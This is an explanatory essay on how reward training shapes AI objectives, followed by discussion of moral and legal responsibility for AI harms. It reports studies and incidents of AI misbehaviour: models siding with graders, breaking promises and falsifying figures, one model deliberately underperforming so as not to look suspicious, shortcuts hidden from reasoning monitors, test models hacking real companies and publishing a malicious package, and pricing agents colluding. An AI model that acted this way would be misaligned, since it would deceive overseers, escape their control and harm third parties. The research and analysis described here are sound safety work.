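The human policy in all these formulas is a model of human behavior, and it can be uncertain about which actions people would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* examines how an advanced agent could exploit that uncertainty.

Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button. An imitator trained on limited observations of the person can't rule out a press, so it gives pressing the button a probability of 0.5%. An agent that presses it 0.5% of the time matches the imitator exactly and incurs no penalty for diverging from it. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because it does something the person never does. More imitation training hardly helps, because giving 0.5% to something the person didn't do raises the imitator's loss by only 0.005.

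Cohen and colleagues prove a much stronger result for an idealized imitator, one that considers every computable model of its demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For any reward function and any kind of event that has not happened yet, once the event happens, there is a policy that comes as close as you like to the highest achievable reward while its total penalty for departing from the imitator stays below a fixed limit from then on. The limit depends on how much code it takes to describe the reward function, the event and one further number, not on how safely the demonstrator behaved.

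The proof pairs every model the imitator considers with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and from then on predicts that the demonstrator will maximize reward. The two models can't be distinguished using data from before the event, and the second model's program is only slightly longer, so the imitator must still assign it some probability. An agent can incur a one-time penalty to act on that probability and then keep maximizing reward with almost no further penalty.

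If the twin needs 1,000 extra bits of code, for instance, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the original's weight. The penalty for switching is logarithmic, so it is only about 693 when β is 1. An agent that gains 0.1 more reward per step by switching makes up for the penalty after about 6,900 steps.

Collecting more human data makes unprecedented events rarer, because most of the simple ones have already happened. But the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions no matter how much driving their developers record.

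The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build, and it is alarming only if getting close to the maximum reward is dangerous, a premise Cohen and colleagues take from other work. The proof also shows only that there is a bad policy with a small penalty for departing from the imitator, and ordinary training might not find it.

### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. The model Mixtral, without further training, wrote the student's lines and also served as the anchor. After each student reply, the teacher's reward was a small network's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive the reply sounded. A conversation ended after 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

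With the usual fixed per-token penalty on KL divergence, the agent either found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered or never learned anything. The researchers switched to a hard limit of 10 or 20 units of KL divergence for the whole conversation.

The teacher learned to send empty messages. These usually get empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5 each, and they leave room for many replies in one conversation. With a budget of 20, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more. Most of the penalty came from the first few empty messages. Once the transcript contained those, the imitator predicted more of them, so continuing added very little to the penalty.

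A budget of 10 is roughly enough to let the model always do something the imitator would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's transcripts above the budget-10 teacher's 85% of the time and above the budget-20 teacher's 89% of the time.

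The experiment was also run with longer conversations but the same total budget, which lowers the average charge per token. With a budget of 10, empty replies were about as frequent as in the shorter conversations, and with a budget of 20 they were more frequent. So a small average charge per token is poor evidence that a model has stayed close to its starting point.

The experiment supports the part of the argument in which a reward-trained agent leads an imitator into simple, unhuman behavior. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing plans are simple *because* they maximize reward, since silence would be simple whether or not it maximized reward. The researchers also acknowledge that a silent teacher is not a catastrophe.

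They propose anchoring the agent to the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which uses the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns. Suppose the earlier exploit's starting probability of 0.001 is the average of two equally plausible models, one that assigns it 0.002 and one that assigns it zero because it predicts the person would never do it. The ordinary imitator uses the average, and with β = 1 the exploit's probability rises to 89%. With the cautious imitator, the probability starts at zero, so no reward can raise it.

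If one of the plausible models is true, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person would. The penalty for diverging from the imitator is then at least as large as the penalty for diverging from the person. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

In exchange, the agent must sometimes stop and ask for help, and the anchor may keep it from the most inventive superhuman plans. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Training several models and using the lowest probability any of them gives an action might be a step toward one. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a disaster is possible, because all the models could miss the same thing.

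### Siding with the grader

The formula describes how reward training shifts behavior, but not whether the trained model has acquired a new goal, such as pleasing whatever scores it. Good behavior in training can't show whether it has.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for such a goal by changing what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts from which it would learn that the grader likes one thing and another authority the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy shows some feature of behavior, the measure is

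gap = logit R (grader wants it, other authority doesn't) − logit R (grader doesn't, other authority does)

where logit means the log odds. A positive gap means the model sides with its grader.

The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. In one of their examples, a model sided with the users and remarked that graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers added a second authority because, in earlier attempts, models that read about only one assumed that the others agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

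Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority nearly every time. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that version, which had started from a model that already favored graders.

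They then took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each. The planted preferences were about trivial points of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preference influenced the models more as training went on. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and inconsistent on the other two.

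In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that finishing was rewarded barely changed its behavior. Believing that honesty was rewarded made it keep its word. The model would therefore have looked good in any test where it knew the grader valued honesty. A second test, in which the model had to falsify figures in a report to succeed, showed the same widening gap.

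Models that had learned to cheat on tests shifted more toward the grader. On one question of style, the average shift was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version of it trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The late version of o3 fails the test of whether a goal holds off-distribution. It kept its skill, but it mostly followed its grader when the grader and its developers disagreed. It is less clear what kind of goal this is, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader. That definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants approval to avoid being modified. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between kinds of task. These versions of o3 also differ from the product OpenAI released because they had no safety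 training.

The effect may not be general, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reward training, but the effect did not appear. This was one person's project on one model, and Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. Still, the result counts against the idea that any amount of reward training makes a model side with its grader.

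### What varied training selects for

The reweighting formula suggests how a trait that nobody rewards can spread. Suppose a model considers how it will be graded in half of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. The grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ignores the reasoning. With β = 1, the share of attempts that consider the grader rises from 50% to 55%. It can't exceed 60%, because by then every attempt succeeds and the trait no longer predicts reward.

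*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In a small simulated policy, a trait correlated with reward became more common and a negatively correlated one became rarer, closely following the equation, though neither trait was part of the reward's definition. A trait that no action displayed could not change, and in the formula a probability that starts at zero also stays at zero.

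The imitator's habits therefore limit what reward can amplify. If only 1% of attempts had considered the grader at the start, the same training would have raised the share to just 1.2%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this dependence on the starting point and calls one of the effects "rich-get-richer". A character learned from text, as in the persona selection model, could matter a lot by determining which traits are common enough for reward to act on.

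A more ambitious account is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, splits the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, so researchers can measure those pressures and test their arguments against each other. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

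An example with invented numbers shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose a narrow habit starts with a weight of 0.01 and works in one kind of task, while the general strategy "find out what the grader wants" starts at one in a million and works in every kind. Training takes 1,000 steps, and a strategy's weight is multiplied by 1.01 at each step where it is rewarded. If training uses only the kind of task where the habit works, both weights grow by the same factor, and the habit's stays 10,000 times larger. With ten equally common kinds, the habit is rewarded in only 100 steps and finishes at 0.027, against 0.021 for the general strategy. With twenty, the habit finishes at about 0.016, below the general strategy.

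*Physics of RL* finds that in a toy model of this sort, enough variety can make reward-seeking win, however unlikely it is at the start. The boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log graph, so each time the starting probability falls tenfold, the variety must grow by about the same factor for reward-seeking to win. The size of that factor in real models is unknown, especially since much of what they learn in one task helps in others.

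Reward-seeking is also only one of the motives that could do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups it with other simple motives that lead a model to do whatever training selects for, and argues that there is no particular reason to expect reward-seeking over the others. The essay calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting, which openly requests the behavior that training rewards, may let a well-meaning model score about as high as a reward-seeker, in which case reward would no longer favor the reward-seeker.

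### Audits of planted goals

To test whether such a goal can be detected, researchers planted one in a model and asked others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just how to exploit particular flaws.

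Four teams who knew nothing of this investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and they worked out the hidden objective by searching the data, looking for telling features inside the network, and questioning the model in unusual ways. For example, they had it write the user's side of a conversation, where it revealed more. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed to find the objective.

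The winning teams could identify the model's goal, and someone who knew that goal could predict the model's behavior in new cases. But the game was easier than the real problem because the training data contained documents that described the flaws in plain English. If a goal came from reward training alone, there would be no such documents, only a long record of attempts and scores.

Later work suggests this matters. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent given the same investigation found the hidden goal 13% of the time, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Investigating agents did better on models that had learned the behavior from documents than on models that had learned it from examples. The most useful tools generated many varied prompts for the suspect model, and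 tools for looking inside it helped less.

All these audits begin with a planted secret, so somebody can check the answer. In an ordinary model, nobody knows whether there is a secret to find. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) wants to be able to answer questions such as whether a model has an objective that it wouldn't admit to if asked. As of July 2026, Steinhardt's group, Transluce, planned to train a separate model on a large collection of experiments with the model under study, and to have it answer such questions in a way that people can check.

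### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the goal sometimes appears in that reasoning. One late version of o3 was asked for an odd number and shown data indicating that a grader would reward an even one. In its reasoning, the model chose to satisfy the grader instead of the request. Højmark and colleagues also recount a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

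The absence of any mention of the grader in a model's reasoning proves much less. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy them in 39–42%, so they sometimes acted this way without mentioning graders. The written reasoning also often doesn't match the action that follows. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader and measured how the models acted. A model that behaves the same whatever it believes about the grader isn't seeking the grader's approval in that task, even if its reasoning discusses grading at length.

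Signals inside the network can provide some of the missing evidence. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training attempts in which neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from other tasks, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence that the model uses that representation in pursuing reward, but it doesn't show a complete objective that ranks outcomes.

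Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google discovered this by accident. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

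We would expect something like this from the reweighting formula. A penalty on the reasoning lowers the reward for shortcuts the model admits to but not for those it doesn't mention, so training shifts probability from admitted shortcuts to unmentioned ones. Someone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have thought the training was working. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes the direct pressure to hide shortcuts, but a model that had learned to satisfy its graders might still leave things out if it believed a grader was reading.

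## Moral responsibility for what the system does

Nobody at Google meant to teach a model to leave its shortcuts unmentioned. If the company had released that model and one of those shortcuts had deleted a customer's records, whether the customer could fairly blame the engineers would depend on what they controlled and could have known.

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) sets out the usual conditions for blame. A person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it, it was in some sense up to them whether it happened (the control condition), and they knew or should have known that their actions could lead to it (the epistemic condition).

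Philosophers disagree about what "should have known" requires. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while knowing it was wrong. George Sher would also blame someone who never noticed doing anything wrong, if their ignorance came from the traits that make them who they are. If an engineer carelessly skips a safety check without ever thinking it mattered, Zimmerman would excuse them, but Sher might not.

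### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that the makers of learning machines often fail to meet these conditions. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This arrangement no longer works when the manufacturer can't say what the machine will do.

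Matthias goes through programming methods in roughly the order in which programmers give up control:

- *Conventional code.* The programmer writes every statement and can inspect and correct all of them, so every error is the programmer's.
- *Expert systems.* The program draws conclusions from written rules in an order the programmer may not know, but people can still read and correct the rules.
- *Neural networks.* The weights hold what the network has learned, and its builders can only find out what that is by testing it.
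- *Reinforcement learning.* Matthias has in mind systems that go on learning while people use them, so their behavior keeps changing and mistakes are part of how they improve.
- *Genetic programming.* A process of random variation and selection writes the program itself.
- *Autonomous agents.* The system acts out of its maker's sight, and the maker may hear of a fault too late to step in.

In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system learns a building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually become as short as possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this half-hour wait.

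The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have known enough to avoid it.
2. When a machine learns, its behavior depends on things that its maker neither wrote nor can fully check.
3. So there are some harms that the maker could not have predicted or prevented.
4. The machine's users are often no better placed, because it works too fast for them or has information they lack.
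5. So for some harms, it is unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He adds that society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so it will have to change its moral practices and its laws. (Blaming the machine would not help. Goetze compares it to King Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather.)

### How much foresight blame requires

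Matthias overestimates how much control programmers have over hand-written code. He says they can always find and fix its errors, but they first have to notice them. The researchers who patched KataGo wrote a rule about when to pass and could read every word, yet the patched program still lost a position that the original had won. People hold programmers responsible for code like this because programmers can test and repair it, even if they didn't foresee everything it would do. The makers of neural networks can also test and retrain them, though less precisely.

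The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. But many of these systems, such as Leela and Maia, play with fixed weights. Testers can put a fixed network through millions of situations before anyone relies on it. They can't cover everything, though. People used KataGo for years before anyone found the ring attack.

The third step is about particular acts, but people often blame one another for taking a risk even when they didn't know exactly how it would turn out. Suppose that on any given day, one elevator in 10,000 strands someone. A manufacturer that has sold 5,000 should expect this to happen about every other day. It can't predict which building, but it can add a hand-written rule that sends an elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the network outputs. Such statistics are enough reason to take a precaution, although Matthias dismisses them because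 they don't guarantee that the machine won't make a mistake.

A better example from Matthias is a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer could have foreseen that the dog might run into someone, but perhaps not that it would start galloping. Any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough, such as "it may hurt someone", and unforeseeable if it is described narrowly enough. A reasonable test is whether the manufacturer would have known from the description what to do. "It may run into someone" passes, because the manufacturer could have responded by limiting the dog's speed.

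Choosing a method that nobody fully understands is also an act that developers control. Matthias concedes in a footnote that an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, and says there may have been no safer system to choose. That is plausible for a vehicle exploring Mars, but less so for elevators, which ran for decades without learning anything. Stockfish's developers replaced a formula they could edit with a network they couldn't, because the network played better. Developers who make the same choice for a machine that can injure people know they are accepting some errors they won't be able to trace. Still, blaming them for taking that risk isn't quite the same as blaming them for an injury, since two companies might take the same risk and only one of them hurt anybody.

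### Four gaps, or too many people

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four problems:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
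| Public accountability | Public bodies' explanations to citizens | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the will and ability to act on it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

They also deny that learning machines created the first gap. In a large organization, everyone involved may have a good excuse even though the result is plainly wrong, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. A self-driving car involves its driver, its manufacturer, several software suppliers, the other drivers whose data it uses, and regulators. Learning worsens the problem by making the car harder to predict and explain. By this reasoning, a hand-coded system from forty contractors could leave a wider gap than a small network trained by one person.

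Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks that AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. By "responsible" Kiener means answerable, or having a duty to account for one's conduct to the people it harmed. Someone who caused or contributed to a harm is answerable if they had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the example of a truck driver who runs over a child despite taking every care. The driver isn't to blame but can't decently treat the accident as somebody else's business. The parents are entitled to ask what happened, and the driver owes them an answer, even if it is only "I did my best, but I failed".

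Kiener then imagines a self-driving car whose software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for safe conditions and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tires that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software error nor the tires would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. The engineer and the owner are answerable, and so are any testers, designers and regulators who contributed. In practice nobody can question them all, and it would be arbitrary to pick a few. Kiener suggests that someone suitable can volunteer to take responsibility, which makes it fair for others to hold that person to account.

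This answers a different question from Matthias's, since the truck driver is answerable but not blameworthy. Kiener replies that once people answer properly to those they have harmed, it is unclear what blame would add, unless the answers reveal a fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that blame adds an incentive, because people who can regularly escape it have less reason to be careful.

Goetze argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the harm their systems do, even if they are not to blame for it. Parents are expected to apologize and help clean up if their child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin. Developers have a similar tie to their systems because they choose the training data, write the reward and decide when training is finished, so it is unclear where their own agency ends. When a system does harm, its developers should apologize, explain what happened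 and try to put it right.

This account applies to all three kinds of objective, since someone has to write the formula, design the reward or choose whom to imitate. Its weakness is that Goetze makes the duty stronger the more a role matters to a person's identity, so an engineer who only cares about the salary would owe victims less than a devoted colleague who did the same work. Goetze also mentions that developers are usually in the best position to anticipate the harm and correct the system, which seems a better basis for the duty.

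### The people whose behavior was copied

Even if small contributions can make someone responsible, Kiener's second condition excludes the beginners whose games Maia learned to imitate. They contributed a tiny amount to each of its blunders, but they had no duty to prevent them. Most probably had no idea that a program would learn from them, so they don't meet the usual conditions for blame either.

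A commuter who runs a red light is to blame for running it, but not for a self-driving car that later learns to do the same from a recording. It would be different if a company had hired the driver to demonstrate good driving, since the job brings a duty to drive well. Someone who publishes malicious text in the hope that a model will learn from it could meet all the conditions for blame.

In most cases, the blame falls on whoever chose the demonstrators. That person can often foresee more than Matthias's argument suggests, because harm that is common in the training records will probably be common in the behavior of a system trained on them. In the chess experiment with clocks, the network that received the clock times as input blundered about as often as the hurried players did. A company that trains a delivery robot on records of hurried couriers should likewise expect the robot to behave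 as they do.

Emergent misalignment is harder to foresee. The first researchers who trained a model on insecure code could hardly have guessed that it would talk about taking over the world. Developers who do the same today have less excuse, because they can read about the result. So what counts as negligent changes as research progresses, even if the training method stays the same.

### The 2026 testing incidents

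In 2026, several Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems while taking tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents involving seven test runs. In each test, the model had to find secret information on another machine in a fictional network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, and they set no limits on which systems it could attack. But a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible.

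Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after concluding that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

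Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's live database.

#### Ordinary negligence

The open connection would have been dangerous no matter where the program's goal came from. A hand-written program that tries common passwords on every machine it can reach would also have broken into strangers' systems.

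Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environment. Neither company knew the connection was open, so their responsibility depends on whether they should have known. They were telling a capable model to attack computers and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so checking that it couldn't reach the internet was an obvious precaution. Anthropic lists this check among the steps that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, along with watching the tests as they ran and reading the logs more thoroughly. The first break-in happened in January, but Anthropic began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test.

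This looks like ordinary negligence, though the published accounts don't settle how to divide it between the two companies. Someone who shares Zimmerman's view would still look for a person who skipped a check knowing it was wrong, and neither account identifies one.

Supervision was also possible, whereas the fourth step of Matthias's argument requires it to be impossible. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior. Another of its monitors, which reviews records afterward, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning kept describing everything as a simulation. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

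#### Learned disposition

The misconfiguration doesn't explain why some models behaved worse than others. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, which had no solution within the permitted limits, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The true rates are probably lower, because the program running the exercises was meant to provoke bad behavior. The models were also right when they concluded that the setting was fake. But the rate for Mythos 5 is so much higher than the other two that its training probably explains the difference.

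Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose rather than through a misconfiguration. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had taken real systems for simulated ones. It revised that view in September, after investigating whether Mythos 5 had good grounds for what it said. Researchers took the responses the model had received during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled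 evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, it said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It gave up its original route only when it received an explicit message that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. Anthropic describes the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness.

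Negligence and disposition are hard to separate in the case of the instructions. In July, Anthropic thought that clear limits on what to attack would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In a later experiment, a reminder of those limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Limits stated once, at the start of a run lasting many hours, might therefore have had less effect than Anthropic first thought. (The replays began when the model was already close to doing harm, so a warning at the outset could have worked better.)

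#### What the developers could have foreseen

The disposition can be traced partly to Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and on these tasks it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company worried that this training made the model lazy, and employees found the version without it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, which did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

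The company now says that leaving out the practice was a mistake based on imperfect information. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of the practice averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Nobody choosing between the two versions could have predicted an upload to PyPI. But Anthropic had already seen milder recklessness in earlier models, and it knew it was leaving out training meant to teach a model when to stop. The description "It may push past its limits if the task is impossible" gives a developer reason to test the model on an impossible hacking task before release. Anthropic had never run such a test with a task that also gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The warning signs were weak enough that harsh blame would be unfair, but this kind of harm was foreseeable.

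Matthias's argument applies best to what is left. Anthropic searched for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, so nobody can trace the trait to one decision. Mild forms appeared during training but did not become more common as it went on, so the model doesn't seem to have learned it directly from the rewards. However, Anthropic believes that cutting the tests off from the internet would have prevented all of the incidents, and nobody would have needed to understand the trait to do that. The unexplained part is mostly why the model behaved as it did, which is closer to a gap in moral accountability than in culpability.

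#### Who answers to the victims

The people answerable by Kiener's standard include those who built the test environment, wrote the instructions, ran the tests and chose which version to release. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is close to what Kiener and Goetze recommend, because one party comes forward and the victims don't have to work out whom to ask. The company also notified the affected organizations, published the Mythos 5 transcript and changed its testing.

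A company that comes forward in this way also supplies most of the evidence about its own conduct. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

Answerability is also limited because Kiener's duty to explain applies mainly when the victims ask. The organizations Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins, so they would not have known to ask.

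## Legal liability for coded and learned behavior

A victim who gets no explanation from an AI's maker can sue, and a court can order the maker to hand over records and pay damages. The victim would normally argue that the maker intended the harm, was careless, or sold a defective product. Whether programmers wrote the behavior or a network learned it matters most for claims about intent and least for claims about defects.

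| Claim | What the victim has to show | Where to look if people wrote the behavior | Where to look if a network learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone meant to cause the harm | The code itself | Prompts, rewards, choice of data, messages between staff |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care caused a foreseeable harm | Code review and testing | Data, training, testing and monitoring |
| Defect | The product was less safe than the public may expect, and this caused damage | How the product behaved | How the product behaved |

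A program's objective is not intent in the legal sense. Ulgen, in *A ‘Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach’ to Legal Responsibility for AI*, points out that AI can cause harm but has no legal agency, and argues against giving it legal personality because people design, develop and deploy it. A court therefore looks for a person who meant the harm to happen, whether through code or through training. A manager who picks a reward because it will teach a sales program to deceive customers has the same intent as one who writes the lies into the program, but when the lies are learned, there is no line of code to prove that intent.

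Courts also recognize degrees of fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) lists intentional, reckless and negligent acts. A developer who reads a test report about a dangerous behavior and releases the product anyway may be reckless without wanting anyone to get hurt.

Negligence depends on precautions. In California, people are liable for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", a rule set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known way of deciding how much care is enough in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Skipping a precaution is careless if

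cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

If a $50,000 test would cut the chance of a $20 million accident from 1% to 0.2%, it would lower the expected loss by $160,000, so a company that skipped it would look negligent. The calculation is the same whether the test checks a hand-written rule or a network. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* describes how developers avoid responsibility by treating "bugs" as unavoidable, and a company could just as easily excuse a learned fault as a quirk of the model.

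In a defect claim under European law, the maker of an unsafe product that injured someone must pay, even if it took every precaution a careful company would have taken.

### High prices, with and without an agreement

Programs with coded, rewarded and imitated goals can all do the same harm by keeping prices above the level that competition would produce.

In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), prosecutors charged David Topkins, a former executive of a company that sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. Topkins had agreed with other sellers to coordinate their prices for certain posters, then wrote code that made the company's pricing software set prices according to the agreement. He agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. The code was useful evidence, but the crime was the agreement, and the sellers would have committed it even if they had changed every price by hand.

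Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) removed the agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, they simulated a market in which two simple learning programs repeatedly set prices. Each program knew only the prices from the previous round and its own profit. It kept a table with a score for every price in every situation, and after each round it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

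new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiments, sets how much weight it gives to future profit. With 15 possible prices for each seller there are 225 situations, so each table holds 3,375 scores. The programs tried random prices at first and gradually settled on the ones with the highest scores.

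In the main setup, each unit cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a cartel would have charged about 1.92. The researchers measured the outcome as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The average in the main example was about 85%, which is what two sellers would earn if both charged around 1.77. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

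The programs also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single round, the other lowered its price too, and over the next several rounds both returned to their earlier prices. This keeps prices up because a seller that undercuts a rival charging 1.77 can raise its profit from about 0.32 to 0.35 for one round, but if both sellers then drop their prices to the competitive level, each earns only 0.22.

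Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they had no way to exchange messages. Each was rewarded only for its own profit. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds would last almost a year, so a real company would probably have to train its program in a simulation first. What the program learned there might not work against actual rivals.

Language models can arrive at high prices sooner. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pricing agents based on GPT-4 into a similar market for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent read recent prices and profits and its own notes, then updated the notes and chose a price. The researchers prompted the agents to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention colluding, but the agents still settled on prices above the competitive level.

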